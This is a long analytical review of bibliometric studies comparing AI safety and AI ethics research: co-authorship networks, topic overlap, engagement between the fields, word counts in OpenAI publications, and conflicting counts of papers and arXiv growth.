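AI safety on its own has a similar structure. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis by social science doctoral students, covers 200 prominent safety papers with 1,815 authors. People with more than one affiliation made up less than 10 percent of the authors, but more than 60 percent of those in the top quarter by betweenness. Many had moved between universities and industry mid-career. The students chose the papers by hand and asked readers to correct the list, so the exact percentages may change.

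The removal test doesn't support the claim that the network is unusually fragile either. After 200 authors were removed, the share of paths through the top 5 percent had fallen by 37 points in the real network, 39 in the null model with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with rewired links. These figures contradict Roytburg and Miller's statement that connectivity fell much faster in the real network than in the null models. The share for the top 1 percent fell to zero in all three networks because all of its members had been removed by then.

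The share can also fall while pairs stay connected through other people. To measure fragility, the researchers would need to report how many safety–ethics pairs lose their connection altogether and compare that with the loss among pairs in the same field.

Removing well-connected authors increased homophily in the author network from 83.1 percent to 85.8 percent after 100 removals and 90.7 percent after 400. The best-connected authors therefore collaborate across AI ethics and AI safety more than others do, which is evidence that they help connect the two fields. Homophily rose less in the paper network, from 71.2 to 74.7 percent after 400 removals. It increased by 15 points for safety papers and fell by 5 for ethics papers, so the removals isolated safety research more.

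### How many steps apart the authors are

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of authors could reach each other within a given number of links.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five coauthorship steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5 percent expected by chance, and the researchers take this as confirmation of the divide. But ethics authors are even less likely to be connected to each other (15.0 percent) than to safety authors. Safety authors form a denser network, possibly because they work in larger teams, and this makes them easier for everyone to reach.

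The 21.5 percent rate expected by chance also seems too high. Shuffling labels leaves all the paths in place, so the expected rate should equal the average over all pairs in the two groups. Weighted using the sizes of the pure groups, the three rates in the table average 18.6 percent. The shuffle may have given safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who probably have more papers and therefore more connections. Pairs from different fields fall less than two points below 18.6 percent, compared with almost five points below 21.5.

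The labels may explain some of that shortfall. If this test used only pure authors, no safety–ethics pair could be direct co-authors, so every such pair would be at least two steps apart. The gap between same-field and cross-field pairs is 2.4 points at five steps and falls to 1.0 point at seven steps, where it is no longer statistically significant.

Roytburg and Miller also calculated a weighted distance, in which two people are closer the more papers they have written together. Typical distances were similar within and between the fields, but pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were consistently a little farther apart. They call this a subtle friction, which describes the result better than "schism", the word they use in the rest of the paper.

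### Why they used co-authorship and left out preprints

Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because writing a paper together is direct evidence of collaboration, and AI researchers usually work in teams. They considered citations noisier, since a citation runs in only one direction and shows little about how the work was received. *What holds AI safety together?*, a student paper, also uses co-authorship for a similar reason, and adds that citation counts are hard to compare fairly in such a fast-moving field.

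The study excluded arXiv preprints for three reasons. Preprints haven't passed peer review, so they may not represent the community. Many later appear at conferences, so some papers would be counted twice. And no one could search for every relevant preprint without following links from known authors or papers, which would make the network look more connected than it is. The last reason is the most convincing, since duplicates can be removed by matching titles.

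Safety researchers publish much of their work outside conferences, so the exclusion could still bias the result in either direction. Including joint reports by large groups of experts would add links between the fields, while including papers from safety organisations that never submit to conferences would mostly add links within safety.

Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their corpus omits journals, technical reports and everything before 2020, and that other definitions of safety and ethics could produce different numbers. They add that the results may not apply to newcomers, because the network excludes the 78 percent of authors who had only one paper. They also note that co-authorship measures social and institutional separation, not whether researchers read and use each other's work. They don't mention the uncertain treatment of mixed authors or the link between labels and collaborations,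 which affect the main result more than the limitations they list.

### The proposals for joint work

Roytburg and Miller make three recommendations:

- shared benchmarks, such as a test that requires a model both to resist jailbreaks and to treat groups fairly
- joint conference tracks, workshops and doctoral programmes that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides
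- combined methods, such as using interpretability tools from safety research to audit algorithms for bias, or using participatory design from ethics to decide which human values an AI system should follow

These are reasonable ideas, but the network analysis didn't test any of them or measure why researchers stay within their fields. Roytburg and Miller infer from the two fields' overlapping themes that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, but researchers can also choose different co-authors because they need different skills. Their claim that the split has led to one-sided international policy documents rests on two examples, the *International AI Safety Report* and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

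Sharing a venue may not be enough to produce joint papers. In the corpus of *Whose Safety?*, 97 percent of safety papers and 66 percent of ethics papers appeared at the same seven machine learning and language processing conferences, so researchers from both fields have had the chance to meet there for years. Requiring researchers from the two fields to write together would be a stronger intervention. Organisers could test it by checking whether participants later publish with people from the other field more often than similar researchers who didn't take part.

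## What the two fields write about and how often they cite each other

Roytburg and Miller measured who writes papers with whom, which does not show whether the two fields study the same problems or read each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 AI ethics papers with 1,780 AI safety papers to examine both questions. The subjects overlap a good deal, but in 95.4 percent of the papers, researchers neither discuss the other field's positions at any length nor connect its concerns with their own.

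### How they chose the papers

The ethics corpus consists of the FAccT and AIES proceedings since 2018, excluding talk and workshop proposals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built the safety corpus from two sources.

They took 383 papers from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025). For that review, they had searched Web of Science and Scopus in November 2023 for AI papers containing a word that begins with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential works. They kept papers that focused on AI, were motivated by the need for safe AI and were useful beyond a single application. For the new study, they also collected 1,397 papers from individual researchers and the websites of 35 laboratories and other organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and RAND. They left out blog posts, which usually lack the necessary metadata.

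The safety corpus is broad. The search for "robust" brought in many papers on keeping statistical models accurate when data are noisy, and this was the most common type of risk in the earlier review. The large laboratories also publish a lot of general machine learning research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's randomly chosen examples from the corpus include a paper that would not be expected to discuss AI ethics, on learning rates, which set how fast a model changes during training.

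The labels also depend on where a paper appeared, not on its subject. *Collective Constitutional AI*, written largely by Anthropic researchers, is about training a language model on principles chosen by the public. It counts as ethics because it appeared at FAccT. The DeepMind preprint *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* must count as safety because it appeared at neither conference. Some of the apparent contact between the fields may therefore come from researchers publishing work on their usual subject in an unexpected venue.

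The stated cut-off date is July 9, 2025, but the examples include papers from the October 2025 AIES proceedings, so collection must have continued after that date.

### Subjects that belong mostly to one field

In a comparison of word frequencies, terms for injustice, racial disparity, participatory design and recourse (ways for people to contest or change an automated decision about them) occur almost only in the ethics corpus. Terms for catastrophic risk, hidden "backdoors" in models and mechanistic interpretability (attempts to work out which computations inside a model produce its outputs) occur almost only in the safety corpus.

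Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then made separate lists of risks and remedies for each field. One of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three remedies, first from its own field's lists and then from both fields' lists. The table below lists some categories typical of one field or the other, with the number of papers in that field's corpus assigned to each.

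| Typical of ethics | Papers | Typical of safety | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design with affected communities | 290 | Unsafe actions while a system learns by trial and error | 138 |
| Gap between actual and perceived fairness | 143 | Circuit analysis (tracing a behaviour to parts of a model) | 66 |
| Lack of recourse | 97 | AI systems that improve themselves | 37 |
| Labour and crowdwork conditions | 59 | Sparse autoencoders (a tool for making a model's internal activity readable) | 26 |
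| Management and surveillance of workers by algorithm | 22 | Help with designing weapons | 21 |
| Unequal effects of climate damage | 12 | Outside tampering with a system's rewards | 3 |

Ethics research is much more concentrated than safety research. Bias in automated decisions is named as a risk in 843 papers, nearly half the corpus, which is consistent with earlier findings that fairness dominates research at FAccT. The largest risk category in safety, "suboptimal modeling choices", has only 282 papers, and much of that work is ordinary engineering.

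Some subjects that are typical of a field are still rare in it. Only three safety papers cover reward tampering, or interfering with the signal that tells a system how well it is doing. The three categories for weapons, cyberattacks and political destabilisation have 81 entries in total. Risks from systems that seek power or resources as a means to other goals are more common, with 120 papers. On the ethics side, the four risk categories for data labour, surveillance of workers, job losses and deskilling have only 62 entries in total. Most researchers in these corpora write about neither catastrophe nor labour, although public arguments often set catastrophic risks against harm to workers and minorities.

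These counts are rough, because nobody checked the coding independently and some labels fit poorly. The randomly chosen example for weapon design is *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers*, which is about how to train algorithms that draw samples from a probability distribution. The example for malicious deepfakes is *Consistency Models*, which presents a fast way to generate images. Either method could in principle help someone do harm, but neither paper is about that. The coder also placed 78 ethics papers under "applied mechanistic interpretability", but that subject's specialised vocabulary hardly occurs in the ethics corpus, so the label probably covered other ways of examining models too.

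### Subjects the fields share

Explanation, benchmarks, governance and human values are common subjects in both fields. The table pairs the closest categories from the two lists.

| Subject | Category in ethics | Papers | Category in safety | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Missing or unusable explanations | 152 | Lack of interpretability | 132 |
| Benchmarks | Unreliable benchmarks | 46 | Inflated benchmarks and results that can't be reproduced | 123 |
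| Governance | Internal and external audits | 153 | Risk assessments and audits | 150 |
| Human values | Finding out people's preferences and values | 114 | Teaching systems human values through rewards | 122 |

Researchers in the two fields often ask different questions about these subjects. Ethics researchers who study explanation ask, for example, whether someone who is refused a loan receives reasons that she can understand and act on. Safety researchers more often want to understand a model's internal workings so that they can monitor or control it. A good answer to one question may be useless for the other, because a list of a model's internal features would not help the loan applicant, and a plain-language explanation might not reveal that a model was pursuing a hidden goal.

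The overlap is closer on benchmarks, where papers in both fields question whether a test measures what its designers think it does. A 2025 AIES paper argues that many benchmarks do not clearly define what they measure. On the safety side, Levinstein and Herrmann examined tools meant to detect whether a language model represents a sentence as true, and found that the tools might be picking up something else, such as whether the sentence contains a negation.

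In governance, ethics researchers focus on who is liable for harm, while safety researchers focus on keeping systems reliable from development through use. Safety researchers mostly study how people could misuse open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Ethics researchers also ask who would control AI, and who could afford it, if such models did not exist.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a program to convert each title and abstract into numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar the corpora were each year. The corpora grew more similar, mainly because safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper. The researchers warn that AI writing tools may have made papers sound more alike. Another likely reason is that both fields turned to language models in these years and now share more vocabulary, even where their questions differ.

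### Four ways of dealing with the other field

Researchers in the two fields can write about the same subject without responding to each other's work. To study this, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read the full papers and score each one from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly the researchers address the other field's positions, priorities and arguments, whether or not they agree with them. Integration measures how far they combine the two fields' concerns in a single argument, method or proposal.

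The instructions tell the model not to count shared topics or techniques as engagement. An ethics paper on a method for aligning language models gets the lowest engagement score unless it also discusses safety research as a field. Combinations of high and low scores give four modes:

- Disengagement is low on both scales. A FAccT paper from 2025 tests whether a ranking of candidates could have come from a fair selection process, and has no need to discuss AI safety.
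- Compartmentalized coexistence is low on engagement but high on integration. *Collective Constitutional AI* combines public deliberation with a technique for aligning models, but does not discuss the main concerns of safety researchers.
- Radical confrontation is high on engagement but low on integration. One ethics paper dismisses the fear of losing control of AI as "an extremely premature set of concerns", because AI would first have to work.
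- Critical bridging is high on both. In an AIES paper from 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that dividing research into near-term and long-term work causes confusion and conflict, and look for ways to cooperate.

The scores cannot fully justify two of these names. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but the model gives the same scores to researchers who had no reason to mention those tensions. They define radical confrontation as an effort to discredit the other side, yet one of their examples is an ordinary academic disagreement, a philosophical reply which says that the arguments that language models cannot have beliefs "rest on a mistake".

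### How often researchers address the other field

Only 163 of the 3,555 papers fall outside the disengaged group. The published figures imply the following split.

| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | about 1,700 | about 1,700 | about 3,400 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Radical confrontation | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Critical bridging | 21 | 38 | 59 |

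Confrontation is rare in both fields but about four times as common in ethics, where about 1.5 percent of papers are confrontational, against 0.34 percent in safety. Among papers that are not disengaged from the other field, 26 of 71 in ethics are confrontational, compared with 6 of 92 in safety.

This does not show that ethics researchers are more hostile. FAccT and AIES publish essays by philosophers, lawyers and social scientists, who have more room to criticise another field than engineers reporting an experiment. The safety corpus is more technical and leaves out blogs and forums, where safety researchers have many of their arguments. A count that included forum posts and social media could easily give a different result.

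Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh observe that much of the confrontation is about how capable AI can become, not which moral values matter. If so, the two sides disagree partly about facts, and evidence about AI's abilities could change people's minds even if their values stay the same.

The model also recorded whether each paper mentioned the other field or its literature. 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers did not. About 1,150 papers did, but at least six out of seven of these otherwise did not engage with the other field.

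These percentages are the closest the study comes to a citation count, but they show little about how much the fields use each other's research, because one citation in an introduction counts as much as twenty in the main argument. They also don't account for how much relevant work each field had to cite. Safety papers may refer to ethics more often because bias and toxicity are routine topics in language model research, while many FAccT papers from 2018 to 2021 deal with loan or court decisions and had little safety research to cite. Measuring the exchange properly would require counting the references in each direction, year by year, and comparing them with the number of relevant papers available.

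### Why human values bring the fields together and robustness does not

The main theme the two fields share is alignment with human values. A language model coded the 163 papers by theme and identified the mismatch between human values and AI behaviour as a theme in about 62 of them (38 percent), fairly evenly across the three modes. Testing and benchmarking was more common, with 88 papers, but that label fits almost any paper that evaluates a system.

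Both fields have reason to write about values. Safety researchers have methods for training a model to follow a set of preferences, but these methods don't determine whose preferences to use or what to do when people disagree. Ethics researchers have long studied those questions, but need technical methods to put their answers into practice. Varshney, for example, argues in an AIES paper that a language model's values should come from the communities that will use it, rather than from one set chosen for everyone. Engineers would have to build models that meet this requirement.

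Robustness research rarely raises such questions. Engineers can test whether an image classifier still recognises a stop sign with a sticker on it without deciding whose values should prevail. In the disengaged group, 20 percent of papers propose remedies involving robustness and resistance to attack. At that rate, about 12 of the 59 bridging papers and 6 of the 32 confrontational ones would do so, but none does. The gap for bridging papers is very unlikely to be due to chance. A similar shortage of papers on noisy data is not statistically significant.

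Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see this as part of a broader pattern. Researchers who address the other field, whether to cooperate or to criticise, usually write about values and governance and avoid the engineering of models. Between 42 and 50 percent of their papers, depending on how they engage, mention discrimination as a risk, compared with 35 percent of papers by disengaged researchers. Fewer of their papers propose fairness methods (18 to 25 percent, compared with 30 percent). These differences are too small to be conclusive with so few papers.

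The scoring rules produce some of this pattern. Under these rules, combining a fairness measure with a robustness technique does not count as integration unless the researchers treat each as a concern of its own field. Showing that a fragile system leads to discrimination is not enough either. Technical papers seldom discuss which field a concern belongs to, so a paper could solve a problem that matters to both fields and still count as disengaged.

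Papers that confront the other field often cover its subjects. Among ethics papers, 17 percent of the categories assigned to disengaged papers came from the safety lists, compared with 30 percent for confrontational papers and 39 percent for bridging ones. Among safety papers, the shares from the ethics lists were 28, 57 and 61 percent, in the same order. Confrontation in these papers therefore does not seem to come from a lack of interest in the other field's subjects.

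### How far to trust the model's scores

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the scores on 272 papers. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was at first only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and reconsidered their own scores.

The higher figures are not independent evidence that the model was right, because its reasons may have persuaded the people who judged it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested a similar effect with 410 people who labelled excerpts from community conversations. Participants who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them, and the model then appeared significantly more accurate when the experimenters used those labels to grade it. These participants were also more confident, but no faster.

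That experiment used paid online workers, who may be easier to sway than two specialists judging their own field. Rechecking disagreements is also reasonable, since the model may quote a relevant paragraph that a person overlooked. The model's reliability is probably between the two sets of figures, but the initial scores are safer to rely on because the researchers gave them without seeing the model's explanations.

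Low kappa values can also be misleading when almost every paper belongs to one group. If two people each find 5 engaged papers among 100, and 3 of these are the same, they agree on 96 papers. Kappa is only 0.58, because they would agree on about 90 by chance. Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) therefore used a different measure, Gwet's AC1, in *DyMT-ESB*, a study of social bias in chatbots. Three people labelled responses independently, and AC1 was 0.76 among them and 0.70 between their majority verdict and the model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could also report AC1 for their first round of scores.

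The main finding, that most papers are disengaged, would hold even if the model had made many errors. If it had missed half the papers that belong outside the disengaged group, disengagement would still be about 91 percent. The counts for the smaller groups are much less reliable. If the model had wrongly moved just 1 percent of disengaged papers into another mode, those errors would make up about 34 of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group. The themes within those 163 papers are weaker evidence still, because a model assigned them and the researchers did not check them independently.

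### The word "ethics" in OpenAI's publications

Vocabulary shows which label an organisation prefers, but it is an imperfect sign of interest because researchers can write about an ethical subject without naming the field. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) found a word such as "ethics" or "ethical" in 16 of 424 web articles (3.8 percent) and 31 of 180 research publications (17.2 percent) that OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. Most of these texts used such words a few times, often in stock phrases such as "ethical standards".

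| Word group, web articles | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Safe, safety | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |

The comparison slightly understates the figure for ethics, because that row probably counts articles while the others count mentions. Its yearly figures add up to 16, the number of articles that contain such a word, but five of those articles use it two or three times. The true total is between 21 and 26 mentions, still far below the 1,688 for safety.

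OpenAI tagged 52 of its research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used an ethics word in the text. Two of the three publications that used these words most had outside co-authors. Company researchers may use these words more readily when they write with academics, but three publications are too few to show this.

Wilfley and colleagues' word counts suggest that OpenAI presents its work to the public as safety, including some work that a FAccT author might call ethics. The counts can't establish their conclusion that OpenAI engages in ethics washing, which means using talk of ethics to protect a reputation without changing what the company does, because they don't measure the company's conduct. OpenAI also almost never uses the word "ethics", which makes it an odd example of a company relying on such talk.

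### Neglect or specialisation

Researchers specialise because nobody can follow everything, so it is usually harmless for a paper not to mention another field. A paper on learning rates or fair rankings gains nothing from a paragraph about a distant debate. Even within AI safety, few papers on noisy data are likely to discuss the views of people who study deceptive AI. Neither Roytburg and Miller nor Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compare their results with other pairs of fields, so the lack of discussion between ethics and safety may be quite normal.

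Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging the two fields but also give reasons to keep them apart. Some disagreements reflect legitimate differences in values, and pressure to cooperate could hide them behind a false consensus. Confrontation can expose assumptions and interests that polite cooperation leaves unexamined. Working separately can reduce friction, and joint proposals might weaken rules that one field would have pressed for on its own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose joint work on particular problems but don't address how to bring the two communities or their philosophies together, because that would require sociological and anthropological research beyond the scope of their study.

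Ignoring each other's work does more damage when one field's remedy affects the other field's problem. The DeepMind preprint on language models reports that methods for reducing toxic speech can make models more biased against marginalised groups. Another paper in the corpus proves that making a learning system both robust and private is harder than achieving either goal alone. Engineers who test a safeguard only against their own field's concerns could miss such effects, and the safeguard may harm people other than those it was meant to protect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore recommend systematic studies of how safeguards interact.

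The fields could also save each other work on auditing. The ethics corpus has 153 papers on audits, but public oversight is a theme in only one of the 21 ethics papers that bridge the fields, compared with 13 of the 38 safety papers that do. Safety researchers who propose independent auditors or incident reporting may repeat work that FAccT authors have already done.

A more useful test of neglect would include only papers to which the other field's work is relevant. Researchers could select ethics and safety papers on the same narrow problem, such as whether a benchmark is valid or how to audit a language model, and count how often each side cites the other's work on that problem.

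## Why the counts disagree

Two counts of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2025 seem to contradict each other. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts all responsible AI research at about 8 percent of accepted papers, a share it describes as flat since 2019. The researchers who had a language model sort every paper at the same conferences found 6.1 percent on safety alone, up from 0.3 percent in 2019. If safety were one part of the AI Index total, fairness, privacy and the other responsible AI topics would have shrunk from nearly 8 percent of papers to under 2 percent.

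### Two selection rules at the same conferences

The three conferences accepted 12,249 papers in 2025. Going by the AI Index shares, about 950 were on responsible AI, and the language model classed 744 as safety papers. If all 744 were among the 950, only about 210 would be left for every other subject, which is implausibly few given that the AI Index team found 462 papers on fairness and 248 on privacy at its six conferences that year. The AI Index keywords must therefore have missed many of the 744.

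Applying both rules to real titles shows how this can happen. The titles below come from the reference list of Stanford HAI's 2025 responsible AI chapter. Not all of them appeared at the three conferences, but the rules can be applied to any title. The last column is a judgement based on the four classes the language model could choose from.

| Title | AI Index keyword in the title | Likely class in the safety count |
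|---|---|---|
| Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep | safety | safety |
| HarmBench: A Standardized Evaluation Framework for Automated Red Teaming and Robust Refusal | red teaming | safety |
| Agent Smith: A Single Image Can Jailbreak One Million Multimodal LLM Agents Exponentially Fast | none | safety |
| Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox | none | safety |
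| Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs | none | safety |
| The Data Provenance Initiative: A Large Scale Audit of Dataset Licensing and Attribution in AI | audit | not safety |
| BBQ: A Hand-Built Bias Benchmark for Question Answering | "bias", if the team searches for the single word | ethics and fairness |
| TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods | none | truthfulness |
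| The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling: Evaluating Racial Classification in Multimodal Models | none | ethics and fairness |

The first two papers meet both rules. The next three are about AI systems causing harm, but Stanford HAI's published keyword list doesn't include "jailbreak", "risk" or "robustness". It includes "adversarial attack" and "adversarial learning", but not "adversarial training". The dataset audit would enter only the AI Index count. The last paper appeared at FAccT and is about ethics, but its title contains no keyword.

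Searching abstracts as well would reduce the difference, since an abstract about jailbreaks will probably mention attacks or safety. Papers on alignment are harder to find this way because neither "alignment" nor "oversight" is a keyword. Of the 2,328 papers in the safety count, 621 (27 percent) are on alignment training or scalable oversight. The keywords also bring in papers on differential privacy, group fairness, causality and fraud detection, which the safety count leaves out.

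This also helps explain the different trends. If the responsible AI share was already about 8 percent in 2019, the three conferences had about 216 responsible AI papers that year, and at most nine of them were safety papers under the narrower definition. Almost all the rest must have been on the older subjects that the keywords describe well. As researchers moved to newer problems, a fixed keyword list would have missed more of their work. For example, if the search's recall fell from 80 to 60 percent, a true share that rose from 10 to 13 percent would appear to stay at about 8 percent.

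*Whose Safety?*, which sorted papers by subject, supports this explanation. Its combined share of safety and ethics papers rose from between 5.5 and 7.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to about 12.5 percent in 2025. It covers more conferences than the AI Index, so the levels aren't directly comparable, but the rise means that the flat 8 percent is probably due at least partly to the keyword list. The safety count has the opposite bias, because its definition fits recent concerns best.

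### The same terms, 14 percent or 1 percent

Counts can disagree even when researchers take their terms from the same source, in this case the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. CSET's *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* counts any paper that contains at least one of 13 terms, which amounts to 14 percent of AI papers. Septiandri and colleagues kept only the 1 percent of papers whose abstracts were closest to their terms.

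A medical paper that calls its model reliable in one sentence would be in the first set but almost certainly not the second. Neither percentage is a good estimate of the field's size, because the first includes passing mentions and the researchers chose the second in advance.

The counts also differ in the types of document they include. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, ETO counts review papers and analytical commentary, which make up little of the main programme at machine learning conferences. This partly explains why ETO's total of 45,000 is so much larger than 2,328, though its broader definition of safety and its coverage of journals must account for more of the difference.

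### Growth compared with AI research in general

The next table divides the growth of each count by the growth of a baseline to account for the overall rise in output. A result of 1 means that the subject grew at the same rate as the baseline.

| Count | Years | Growth of the count | Growth of the baseline | Growth in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, ETO | 2017–2022 | 4.2-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.9 |
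| Safety, three conferences | 2023–2025 | 7.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 4.0 |
| Responsible AI, six conferences | 2019–2025 | 4.6-fold | 4.5-fold | 1.0 |
| Ethics, *Whose Safety?* | 2020–2025 | 3.8-fold | 3.1- to 4.4-fold | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Ethics, Web of Science | 2023–2024 | 2.1-fold | 1.06-fold | 2.0 |
| Ethics, Scopus | 2023–2024 | 2.2-fold | 1.06-fold | 2.1 |

The baseline for ETO is all AI articles, and for *Whose Safety?* it is all accepted papers. For the two conference counts, it is papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which leaves out AAAI, FAccT and AIES. For the two databases, it is AI publications in computer science. Stanford HAI puts these at about 258,000 in 2024, only 6.3 percent more than in 2023.

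Safety research grew faster than AI research overall by every measure. It also outgrew the other subfields that ETO tracks. From 2017 to 2022, the number of safety papers increased by 315 percent, compared with 121 percent for computer vision, 104 percent for language processing and 54 percent for robotics. Starting from a small base raised safety's growth rate, but a handful of early papers can't explain why its share nearly doubled across tens of thousands of articles.

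The measured growth of AI ethics research depends on where it is published. Ethics papers at the conferences grew at roughly the same rate as other papers. In the databases, which include medicine, education and business, ethics articles doubled in a year when AI publications barely grew. Both results are consistent with AI ethics spreading into applied fields, and together they suggest that most of its growth relative to AI research as a whole has happened outside computer science.

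The database result holds up over a longer period. Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013, and output grew about 2.5-fold over the next eleven years. The ethics count in Web of Science grew 6.6-fold from 2020 to 2024, which would be 2.6 times as much even if all the growth in AI publications had come after 2020. Irrelevant records don't explain the jump in 2024. Even if they had risen from 20 to 40 percent of the Web of Science results that year, relevant articles would still have increased by 56 percent.

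The baseline is the weaker part of this comparison. It covers only computer science, while many of the ethics articles are about AI in hospitals or schools, where AI research may have grown much faster than 6.3 percent. A better baseline would be the number of AI articles in the same database across all subjects.

CSET also found that use of its 13 terms grew faster than AI research between 2010 and 2021. This is weaker evidence because a word can become fashionable in abstracts without more people studying the subject.

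### The surge in arXiv submissions

Most of these counts end before the largest recent change in scientific publishing. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The Polish radio station RMF24 gives 26,646 for September 2025 (*Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*). Submissions therefore grew by an average of about 10 percent a year until 2024, then by 30 percent in the next year and 51 percent in the year after.

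A subject whose preprints doubled between September 2024 and September 2026 only kept pace with arXiv as a whole. arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew much faster, with submissions rising more than sixfold in those two years, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. An ethics topic in that section could triple its output and still lose half its share of submissions.

The findings of growth described above still hold despite the surge. The database counts stop in 2024, and the conference results for safety are shares, which already account for rising output and kept growing into 2026. Responsible AI papers at the six conferences rose by only 19 percent in 2025, while arXiv submissions grew faster and the three large conferences accepted 38 percent more papers.

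Boboris attributes part of the increase in papers to AI tools that make research faster, and notes that repositories are receiving more submissions per author. If each researcher writes twice as many papers, a field's output doubles without anyone new joining it. For 2025 onwards, the number of different authors would be a better measure of how many people work on a subject than the number of papers.

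Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month. The cap hasn't reversed the growth in submissions so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 new papers that October. A co-authored paper counts only towards the uploader's limit, so large teams can divide their submissions among members.

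Another rule affects ethics research more directly. The Decoder reports that arXiv's computer science section now relies on earlier peer review to screen review articles and position papers, which moderators used to accept at their discretion. Ordinary research papers on the social effects of technology are exempt. Because ethics researchers write many essays and reviews, arXiv paper counts that span the change would probably understate growth in ethics more than growth in technical safety work.

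### What the databases leave out

None of the AI ethics studies reports what share of the relevant conference papers, books or law reviews its database contains. A broad search on responsible AI by Zhang and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much one database misses. It returned 10,043 records from Web of Science and 12,952 from Scopus, with about 4,700 in both. Scopus therefore contained 47 percent of the Web of Science records, and Web of Science 36 percent of the Scopus records.

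If the two sets were independent samples of one literature, its total size would be

10,043 × 12,952 / 4,697 ≈ 27,700

The merged set of 18,298 would then be missing about a third of the literature. This estimate could be too high or too low. Zhang and colleagues searched only each database's own AI categories, and an article may be in both databases but in the AI category of only one, which makes the literature look larger than it is. But both databases cover well-known journals better than obscure ones, so articles in obscure journals are likely to be missing from both, which makes the literature look smaller.

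**Conference papers.** Stanford HAI's chart for 2024 shows about 124,000 AI publications in journals, 62,500 in preprint repositories, 62,000 at conferences and 13,000 in books. (The accompanying text gives journals 62.8 percent of the total, but the share from these figures is 47 percent.) Tararina and colleagues kept only research and review articles, which would exclude roughly half of AI research in general. Leaving out conference papers makes AI ethics look more medical and managerial than it is, because much of the technical work on fairness appears at conferences.

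Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, argue that OpenAlex and DBLP, a computer science database, now cover conference papers well enough for bibliometric research. That seems reasonable for older proceedings at leading conferences. Recent proceedings can still be missing, as those of NeurIPS and ICML 2025 were when Roytburg and Miller built their corpus.

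**Books and law reviews.** Books make up only 5 percent of the AI publications in Stanford HAI's chart, but the chart covers computer science, and philosophers and lawyers publish more of their work in books. Legal scholars also write for law reviews, many of which American law schools publish. Researchers whose data omit books and law reviews would underestimate work on liability, regulation and rights, and so overestimate the share of AI ethics that is technical fairness research.

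**Other languages.** Stanford HAI's publication count, ETO's safety count and the searches by Tararina and colleagues all depend on English text. Adding arXiv papers doesn't fix this, because Physics Today reports that arXiv now requires a full English version of every paper, whereas an English abstract used to be enough. Leaving out work in other languages lowers the totals for China and other countries with their own scholarly journals, and probably hides ethical debates that matter more outside the West.

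The number of articles missed in Chinese-language journals is unknown, but it could be large enough to matter. In ETO's latest figures, China has 12 percent of the safety articles and the United States has 21 percent. If including Chinese-language journals increased China's article count by half, its share would rise to 17 percent, much closer to the American share.

Two analyses of the same database, OpenAlex, give very different figures for China's share of AI research. Stanford HAI reports 17.8 percent in 2024, while *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) reports nearly 36 percent in 2025. Much of the difference comes from how they treat papers with no known country. These papers make up 39 percent of Stanford HAI's total, and without them China's share would be 29 percent. Hung calculated shares only from papers with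 known affiliations, which are about 51 percent of the AI publications in OpenAlex. Hung also used fractional counting and a narrower definition of AI.

Papers without affiliations lower every country's share in the first method, as they do in ETO's safety figures. In the second method, they distort the ranking if some countries' papers are more likely than others to lack affiliations. Stanford HAI attributes the recent rise in papers with an unknown country to changes in the database's records, so part of the American decline in that data may not be real.

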